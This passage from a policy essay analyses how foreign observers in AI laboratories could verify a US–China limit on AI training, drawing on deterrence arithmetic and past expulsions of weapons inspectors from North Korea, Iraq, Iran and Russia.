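Suppose the leading state would gain 100 by breaking an agreement and lose 300 if its rival and others responded. (These figures are invented and unrelated to the earlier example.) If *r* is the chance of a response, breaking the agreement is worth 100 − 300*r* on average. The leading state is deterred only if *r* is more than one third.

Without observers, the leader might put the chance at 20 per cent, perhaps because it expects its rival to spend months arguing over satellite pictures. Breaking the agreement would then be worth 40. If the leader first had to expel the observers, and expected this to raise the chance to 40 per cent, breaking the agreement would be worth −20, so it would keep its promise.

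The same 20-point rise would achieve nothing from 5 to 25 per cent, because the leader would still cheat, or from 50 to 70 per cent, because the leader was already deterred. The presence of troops moved Musgrave and Ward's respondents by only about 3 points. If expelling engineers moved governments as little, observers would make a difference only if the chance was already just over 30 per cent.

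The leader could also cheat without expelling anyone, and a response would then depend on the engineer noticing. If her discovery of a breach brought a response 40 per cent of the time, she would have to notice more than 83 per cent of breaches to deter the leader. That is a lot to expect of someone who was there mainly so that her absence would be noticed.

Slack found that attackers look for methods that do not trigger the tripwire. In a laboratory, the host could revoke the engineer's badge access to one floor in March and her login to one server in May. Schelling illustrated this tactic with a child who is told to stay out of the water but puts his feet in. If his parents allow that, he is soon swimming out of sight. China would have to decide in advance which loss of access it would treat as an expulsion.

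### Nobody mourns an expelled engineer

An expelled observer goes home unharmed. Governments expel diplomats fairly often, and the public usually forgets within days. If people support escalation because they want revenge, as Musgrave and Ward found, an expulsion gives them very little to avenge. The host can also say that the observer was spying, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether this is true.

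Beijing has a lot of control over what its citizens hear, so it could turn a Chinese observer's expulsion into a national insult or keep it out of the news. That control weakens the tripwire, which is supposed to leave the government no choice about responding. If Beijing can choose whether to anger the public, the Americans can hope to persuade it not to.

Governments also dislike being trapped into war. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, American leaders saw that the deaths of a few soldiers might draw them into a war they didn't want, so they took steps to make such deaths less likely. China might bring its engineers home early in a crisis, which would remove its tripwire.

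### A response that would be believed

The two governments could agree in advance on a response to take the place of public anger. It would have to hurt the leading state enough to deter it, though a more severe response could deter even if it were less certain to be carried out.

| Cost of the response to the leader | How likely it must be to deter a gain of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | More than 10 per cent |
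| 300 | More than 33 per cent |
| 150 | More than 67 per cent |
| 100 or less | Even certainty is not enough |

A fast breakout would move the leader down this table. If its advance cut the damage from a response from 300 to 150, the response would have to be more than 67 per cent likely to deter the leader, so the 40 per cent in the example would no longer be enough.

Military strikes would hurt the leader most, but they are the least credible threat because they could start a war that ruins both sides. Sanctions are more credible. In a 2022 Morning Consult poll about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, reprinted by the Asan Institute, people in all six allied countries surveyed preferred sanctions to sending troops. In Britain, 46 per cent supported sanctions and 16 per cent sending troops. But sanctions had majority support only in Australia, and they might be even less popular as a response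 to the leader revoking an observer's access to a laboratory.

China could also announce that it would drop its own limits on AI training on the day its observers lost access. This threat would be credible because China would probably want to drop them anyway. But if China were far behind in AI, carrying out the threat might not hurt the United States very much.

Any written promise to respond is likely to have loopholes. Reiter and Poast point out that the United States put them in its alliance treaties after 1945 so that it could decide for itself how much help to give. Governments that promised sanctions over an expelled observer would probably want the same freedom, and the leading state's lawyers would see the loopholes in the text.

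An automatic response would avoid this. For example, the leading state could deposit money with a bank in a third country, which would pay it out if a week passed without the observers confirming that they were at work. If China received the money, it would have a reason to get its own engineer expelled, perhaps by ordering her to steal something, so the money could go to a third party instead. The host could also keep the right to expel an individual, as long as it admitted a replacement within a few days. Only a post left vacant for longer would then trigger the payment.

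Reiter and Poast's advice to armies suggests a different solution, sending a force that can slow the attacker down. Thirty engineers cannot hold a data centre, but the governments could arrange for its chips to stop working unless the observers entered a new code every week. The host would then have to get round the lock before it could use the chips for a breakout, which would give its rival time to respond. Like most of the proposed monitoring devices, the lock would need serious testing before either state could rely on it, and the host would have months alone with the chips to study it.

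### Whose people are at stake?

Williamson (1983) explained in *Credible Commitments* that hostages can secure a business deal as well as a treaty. He distinguished credible threats, which one side makes to try to gain an advantage, from credible commitments, in which both sides act to protect a relationship. For instance, a manufacturer that builds a special factory to supply one customer may want the customer to put up something of its own, so that both lose if the customer walks away.

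A hostage can make a promise more believable in three ways. It gives the promiser more to lose by cheating, it may compensate the victim, and offering it suggests that the promiser intends to keep the promise. In the example, breaking the agreement was worth 40 to the leader when the chance of a response was 20 per cent. If the leader had also handed over something it valued at more than 40, and was certain to lose it by cheating, it would keep its promise even without observers.

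The Chinese engineer cannot secure an American promise in this way, and she may protect the laboratory. China would hesitate to bomb a data centre with 30 of its engineers inside. If that hesitation cut the chance of a Chinese response from 40 to 20 per cent, the observers would cancel the deterrence they were sent to provide, and a leader planning a breakout might prefer to keep them in the building. The observers would not protect the laboratory from sanctions, and probably not from a cyberattack.

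Only a reciprocal exchange puts the leader's people at stake. Forking Paths' *The Hannibal Directive and the Dark Politics of Hostages* says that Chinese states exchanged "hostage sons", usually princes, between 771 and 256 BC. Schelling noted that ancient enemies even exchanged spies, so that each could send information the other would believe. *The Giving of Hostages* (2016) describes hostages given freely as "emissaries of trust" and considers how the idea might have applied to the Cold War superpowers. An American engineer in Hangzhou could be both observer and hostage, reporting on China's laboratory while giving Washington something to lose.

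American troops in Estonia are a modern parallel, since they risk American lives to back an American promise. Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg studied whether such deployments reassure the allies they are meant to protect. In *Rethinking Reassurance* (2018), they argue that token forces may not, because the allies may fear that Washington would withdraw them in a crisis or do nothing if they died. They later surveyed defence experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe and found that substantial fighting forces reassured these experts most. Mastro, in *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, doubts that this tells us much about Asia. She also argues that whether a force is a tripwire depends on the risk its members face, not on how many there are.

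Beijing could have the same fear about the American in Hangzhou, since Washington could call him home before it broke the agreement. If he left the week before a large training run, Beijing would at least have a warning. But the United States could avoid giving one by rotating its staff often enough that his departure would look routine.

A hostage should also be worth more to the giver than to the holder, or the holder may want to keep it. This rules out model weights, which China would want to keep. Sending America's best AI engineers raises the same problem, because a Chinese laboratory would like to have their knowledge. Money in a third country is better in this respect, although the leading state might need to deposit an enormous sum to outweigh a decisive advantage in AI.

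Another objection comes from game theory. A hostage deters only if the holder would carry out the threat after a breach, when harming the hostage can no longer prevent it. If China would gain nothing by punishing an American engineer and would lose the sympathy of other countries, Washington may expect China to let him go.

### Detention

China could put pressure on Washington by detaining the engineer unharmed. In 1999 Shaul Mofaz, the head of Israel's armed forces, said that an abducted soldier, unlike a dead one, was "a national problem". A family can campaign for a living prisoner for years. The Wilson Center's *Why Taking Hostages Is Such a Potent Tool in Warfare* notes that hostage-taking has forced governments into prisoner swaps, payments and changes of policy. Detention might therefore produce the public anger that expulsion does not.

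The obvious way to hold observers hostage would be to charge them with espionage, because their job is to collect information and send it abroad. In December 2018, days after Canada arrested an executive of the Chinese company Huawei at America's request, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. It accused them of spying and held them for more than 1,000 days. It released them on the day the executive was allowed to leave Canada, though it denied that the cases were connected.

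If observers had diplomatic immunity, as the inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna did, a host that respected it could only send them home. But by Mastro's standard, observers who risk only expulsion would barely count as a tripwire, and they would be useless as hostages. Governments would have to choose between the observers' safety and whatever deterrence their exposure might add. Because the evidence for that deterrence is so weak, governments should grant the immunity and use money or equipment as collateral.

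Deliberately leaving an observer exposed would also be hard to defend. A 1979 international convention makes it a crime to detain someone and threaten to keep holding them in order to force a government to act, and the laws of war forbid using people to shield a target. Unlike the soldiers in Berlin, an engineer working as an observer would not have joined an army. She might accept some danger if her government explained it honestly before she signed up, but her partner and children, who might live with her for years, would be exposed too.

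An observer's consent would also mean least in a crisis. If relations broke down and she asked to leave, her government might tell her to stay, because her absence could set off the response both countries were trying to avoid. The contract should therefore let her go home at any time without giving a reason, and her government should keep a replacement ready who has agreed to take her place in a crisis.

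## How easily can access be withdrawn, and what does withdrawal signal?

A host can end an observer's access within hours, often without admitting it. In 2009 nuclear inspectors left North Korea two days after it told them to go. In 2022 Russia closed its missile bases to American inspectors, and almost six months passed before the United States formally called this a breach. Some hosts that ended inspections were building weapons and others were not, so the observer's government has to work out what the loss of access means.

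### Ways to end access

The American laboratory could simply send the Chinese engineer home. If an agreement gave her a right to be there, nobody could dispute that she had lost that right. Most other methods leave the host more room to dispute whether access has been lost.

| Method | What the host can say | Is it a clear breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Expelling all the observers | They were spying, or the other side broke the agreement first | Yes, unless the agreement allows it |
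| Refusing or delaying visas | The paperwork is late, or sanctions forbid it | Only once a deadline in the agreement has passed |
| Rejecting named observers | The agreement gives every host this right | Usually not |
| Cancelling accounts | There was a software fault or a security alert | Yes, if the agreement lists the systems and the longest permitted outage |
| Closing the site "temporarily" | There was a fire, an epidemic or a security incident | Not at first |
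| Moving the work elsewhere | It was an ordinary business decision | Only if the host had to declare new sites |

Moving the work to another building is the hardest form of withdrawal to challenge, because the observer keeps her desk, badge and login but has no right to enter the building where the best researchers now work. A government can also withdraw access under a general law, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it cut off Anthropic's foreign staff without mentioning observers.

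A patient host would combine several methods. It might reject the most expert member of a team of six, take four months to issue her replacement a visa, and close one floor for repairs. Each step would have an innocent explanation, and the host could reverse any of them if its rival objected strongly enough.

### North Korea's two expulsions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) kept inspectors continuously at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex from November 1994. Under a deal with the United States, North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. The oil deliveries then stopped.

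North Korea said it was ending the freeze because it had lost the oil. It began cutting the inspectors' seals and disabling their cameras on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, called this "a dangerous precedent" (IAEA, 2002).

In January 2003 North Korea also left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that a notice it had given in 1993, and then suspended, had only one day left to run. The other members never issued an agreed statement on whether the withdrawal was valid, so even a break this open left room for legal dispute.

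The inspectors had been guarding about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for several bombs. Hecker, the former Los Alamos director, visited in January 2004 and found the storage pond empty. His hosts told him they had extracted the plutonium between January and June 2003. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006.

IAEA inspectors returned to North Korea in July 2007 to verify a new shutdown. In September 2008 North Korea had them remove their seals from the plant that extracts plutonium, and on 9 October it barred them from the whole complex. According to the IAEA's chronology, it let them back in four days later. During those four days, the United States met North Korea's demand to be taken off the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, so this closure looks like a bargaining move.

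The next withdrawal of access was permanent. On 14 April 2009, during a standoff over a rocket launch, North Korea told the inspectors that it was ending all cooperation. They removed their seals the following day and left on 16 April, according to the IAEA (2009). Four American experts monitoring the site also had to leave, The Washington Times (2009) reported. North Korea tested a second bomb on 25 May, less than six weeks later.

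North Korea had almost certainly made the plutonium for that bomb before the inspectors left, so expelling them did not make the test possible. But it did help the country hide a new uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, which Hecker's hosts showed him in November 2010. The plant was inside a building that inspectors had once monitored, and his hosts said construction had begun in April 2009.

### Iraq's closed doors

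Iraq had less to hide, but it wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, and it accused UNSCOM's inspectors of spying for the United States, with some justification. In November 1997 it expelled the American inspectors, and UNSCOM withdrew most of the others in response. The inspectors returned about a week later.

On 31 October 1998 Iraq stopped all of UNSCOM's work. According to the UN's record, the inspectors left on 11 November, Iraq backed down on 14 November under threat of air strikes, and the inspectors returned on 17 November. On 15 December UNSCOM reported that Iraq was still withholding documents and blocking some inspections. The IAEA, which handled the nuclear inspections, reported that it had received enough cooperation to do its work. According to the Arms Control Association, the American and British governments had ordered an attack two days before UNSCOM's report because they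 expected it to be bad.

UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors just before the bombing began on 16 December, and they never returned, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. UNSCOM therefore chose to leave, though Iraq's obstruction led to that decision and Iraq then kept the inspectors out. An AI agreement would need a rule for observers withdrawn by their own side. If Beijing called its engineer home during a crisis, the laboratory might refuse to readmit her and claim that it had never expelled anyone.

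For nearly four years, no inspectors from UNSCOM or its successor worked in Iraq, and many governments suspected that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for more than a year. It found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme and had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons, though it had been developing missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit.

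### Iran's slow withdrawal

Iran reduced inspectors' access in stages. In February 2021 it stopped the additional monitoring it had accepted in the 2015 nuclear deal, citing American sanctions. Cameras kept running, but Iran withheld the recordings. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised it, Iran took down 27 cameras. In September 2023 it rejected about a third of the IAEA's core group of experienced inspectors for Iran, as its inspection agreement formally allowed it to do.

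Throughout these years, inspectors could still enter Iran's declared enrichment plants. They reported a growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, much closer to the 90 per cent needed for a bomb than to the 3.67 per cent the deal allowed. Iran therefore concealed only part of its programme. Foreign governments had a fairly good idea of how much uranium it had but knew less about its activities elsewhere, such as in its centrifuge workshops.

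Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and in July a new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the IAEA. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has kept inspectors out of the sites bombed in 2025 ever since. In the three months before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station.

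The IAEA therefore reported on 13 November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the 2025 strikes, and what happened to it is still uncertain, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. In October the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called access "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

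Iran's ambassador to the IAEA replied that blaming his country reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Iran's deputy foreign minister said no inspectors would see the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. The newspaper also reported that Grossi had seen no sign in October of Iran repairing or rebuilding the sites.

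Outsiders cannot yet tell whether Iran is preparing a bomb or hiding what is left of its nuclear program from the next air strike. A state that expects its rival to bomb or sabotage its AI laboratories has the same innocent reason to send observers home, because their reports could help the rival choose targets.

### Russia's "temporary" exemption

New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, let American inspectors visit a Russian base, choose one missile and count the warheads on it. The two countries stopped inspections in 2020 because of Covid. When the United States tried to resume them, Russia announced on 8 August 2022 that it was temporarily exempting its sites from inspection. The treaty's protocol allowed this "in exceptional cases", according to DFNC's *Temporary Measures*.

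Russia argued that Western sanctions made it hard for its inspectors to get visas and fly to the United States, and that Covid was still dangerous. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) said Russia would cancel its exemption from inspections once these problems were solved. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Russia’s Suspension of Nuclear Weapons Inspections Is Latest Blow to Arms Control* calls the sanctions argument disingenuous, because governments could have made exceptions for treaty inspectors. It suggests that Russia acted because the Americans had given notice of an inspection within days.

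That November, Russia called off a meeting of the commission that settled disputes under the treaty, and the United States declared Russia in breach on 31 January 2023, the Arms Control Association reported. Four weeks later Russia suspended the whole treaty. Russia had earlier complained about visas, but by this time President Putin wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine before he would return to the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The exemption lasted until the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

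American intelligence nevertheless found little cheating. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses high confidence that Russia did not exceed the treaty's limits on a large scale in 2024. Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for part of the year. The remaining doubt was about warhead numbers, which inspectors used to check, because satellites can count missile launchers quite well but not the warheads inside each missile.

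### How much does an expulsion prove?

North Korea tested bombs after both expulsions, but Iraq had not rebuilt its programme and Russia apparently stayed close to its limits. Four countries are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that an expulsion is weak evidence of cheating if innocent hosts also expel people.

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the United States is attempting a breakout. Suppose it also expects a host that is breaking out to expel its observers 90 per cent of the time, and any other host to do so 10 per cent of the time, perhaps in a quarrel over spying. Of 1,000 such hosts, 50 would be breaking out, and 45 of them would expel their observers. Of the other 950, 95 would also do so. Hosts that were breaking out would therefore account for 45 of the 140 expulsions, so an expulsion should raise Beijing's estimate from 5 per cent to about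 32 per cent.

Suppose the agreement penalised every expulsion, and as a result only 2 per cent of innocent hosts still expelled their observers. There would then be 19 expulsions by innocent hosts and 45 by hosts that were breaking out, so about 70 per cent of the 64 expulsions would come from hosts that were breaking out.

The difference matters because Beijing has to decide whether to respond. If it considered a missed breakout three times as bad as a needless confrontation, it should respond whenever the chance of a breakout was above 25 per cent. At 32 per cent it would respond, and would be wrong about two times in three. The penalty would reduce that error rate to about three in ten.

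But the penalty might also lead a guilty host to keep its observers and hide the work. If only 20 per cent of hosts that were breaking out expelled anyone, about 34 per cent of expulsions would come from hosts that were breaking out, which is hardly better than with no penalty. The observers' continued presence would also reassure Beijing much less, because 4 per cent of the hosts that kept them would be breaking out, compared with 0.6 per cent in the first example. The penalty would still force a guilty host to hide its work from observers who might notice something.

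A string of small restrictions can be as informative as an expulsion. If a host that is breaking out is one and a half times as likely to impose each restriction as a host that is not, a single restriction raises the 5 per cent chance of a breakout to only about 7 per cent. Five unrelated restrictions raise it to about 29 per cent. But if all five have the same cause, such as an office move, they should count as one. Beijing would therefore need someone to list every cancelled login and late visa and ask the laboratory about each.

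An expulsion of observers after an attack may not be evidence of a breakout. If innocent and guilty hosts are both 90 per cent likely to send observers home once bombs have fallen, an estimated 5 per cent chance of a breakout is still 5 per cent after the expulsion.

### Warning time and response time

Even a correct warning is useful only if the rival still has time to act on it. That time runs from the loss of access until the host gains a decisive advantage. Before then, the rival has to confirm what has happened and agree on a response, and the response has to take effect.

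Governments have usually been slow:

| Loss of access | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 31 October 1998 | American and British air strikes | 46 days |
| North Korea, 27 December 2002 | IAEA board refers it to the Security Council | 47 days |
| North Korea, 27 December 2002 | Security Council expresses concern | 103 days |
| North Korea, 16 April 2009 | Security Council tightens sanctions, after a nuclear test | 57 days |
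| Russia, 8 August 2022 | United States formally declares a breach | 176 days |
| Iran, June 2025 | IAEA board refers it to the Security Council | About 15 months |

The United States and Britain used force most quickly against Iraq, which turned out not to have rebuilt its weapons programme. They already had forces nearby and had threatened for months to use them. North Korea did go on to build nuclear weapons after expelling inspectors in 2002, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions until after the country's first nuclear test in 2006.

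With nuclear material, governments at least have some time. The IAEA estimates that a state would need one to three months to turn the plutonium in spent fuel into metal parts for a bomb. The fuel is intensely radioactive, so workers have to process it behind heavy shielding, and the plant releases a gas that neighbouring countries may detect. North Korea said the job took more than five months. Other governments had time to stop it but had no option they were willing to use.

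Russia could have loaded stored weapons onto its bombers fairly quickly after the American inspectors stopped coming, but adding warheads to missiles takes longer. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States would need many months to add them across its submarine fleet. Even if both countries had nearly doubled their deployed arsenals, as they theoretically could, each could still have destroyed the other. Late warning of a buildup was therefore tolerable, because neither side would have gained a decisive advantage.

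After expelling a foreign engineer, an AI laboratory could copy a model to another site before she reached the airport. If the promise was never to give the model to the armed forces, her expulsion would come too late as a warning to prevent the transfer. A limit on training is easier to protect because a large run takes weeks or months. But the cluster keeps working after she leaves, so her hosts could start a run without building or restarting anything.

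Suppose the laboratory needs 90 more days to gain its advantage (the figures here are invented too). Beijing takes 10 days to be sure that the engineer is not going back, 60 to agree on a response and 45 to make it work. The response therefore takes 115 days and comes 25 days too late. If Beijing had settled on the response in advance and could approve it in 10 days, it would finish with 25 days to spare.

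Those 25 days would not be guaranteed either, because the host chooses when to expel her. A government planning a year-long breakout would try to keep the engineer in place for the first eleven months and expel her only when it could no longer hide the work. Beijing would then have 30 days, which is too few even for the faster plan. Her presence would still have made those eleven months riskier for the host, and that added risk may be worth more than the warning her expulsion gives.

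Short warnings also push governments toward the most dangerous responses. Of the responses Choussat and Khoja suggest, only a cyberattack could do much to disrupt a training run due to finish in a month, and it could easily lead to a wider conflict. Export controls and sabotage of chip suppliers would mostly affect chips the laboratory had not yet received.

### Making withdrawal costly

The simplest penalty is to expel the other side's observers in return. On 1 June 2023 the United States revoked the visas of Russia's New START inspectors and withdrew the clearances for their aircraft. The State Department noted that Russia had not used its own right to inspect since at least June 2022, so Russia lost little by this, and it never resumed inspections.

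The threat of reciprocal expulsion would deter a host more if it valued what its own observers saw abroad. A leading state might not much miss an observer in Hangzhou, because its rival's laboratory would be behind its own. Retaliating would also leave both governments without observers when each most wanted to know what the other was doing.

An automatic penalty does not depend on what the host's own observers are learning, and it spares governments weeks of arguing about how to respond. Its weakness is the definition of withdrawal. If the text allowed temporary closures in exceptional cases, as New START did, a host could claim an exception indefinitely.

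One solution is to limit how many days a laboratory can exclude observers, so that nobody has to judge its reasons. Each laboratory could exclude them for up to five days a year for any reason, such as a fire or a security alert, and would face a penalty for every day after that. If the host moved chips or researchers to a new site, the observers would have a right to follow them.

The penalty for withdrawing access could start small and rise each day, so that a host with a real emergency would not lose everything at once. Five days without a penalty would be far too short to hide a large training run but more than enough to copy a model. A host that had promised not to copy one should therefore face the penalty from the first day at the sites where it stores the weights.

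Remote sensors could keep working after observers leave. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by researchers at Oxford, finds that governments could probably verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. But sensors inside a building also need the host's permission. North Korea disabled the IAEA's cameras before it expelled the inspectors, and Iran let cameras run for more than a year without handing over the recordings. Sensors should therefore send their readings abroad continuously, so that the rival at least has the data until the host cuts the connection.

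Satellites and electricity measurements on the public grid need no permission, but their limit is similar to that of the satellites that watched Russia. They could show that a data centre was still running at full power after the engineer left, but not whether it was training a forbidden model or serving customers.

Sensors also break down. If each of three sensors had a 2 per cent chance of failing in a given week, and they failed independently, all three would fail in the same week only about eight times in a million weeks. But a power cut could disable all three at once, and a host could arrange one. The agreement would need to treat a sensor outage like a locked door and count it against the same five days.
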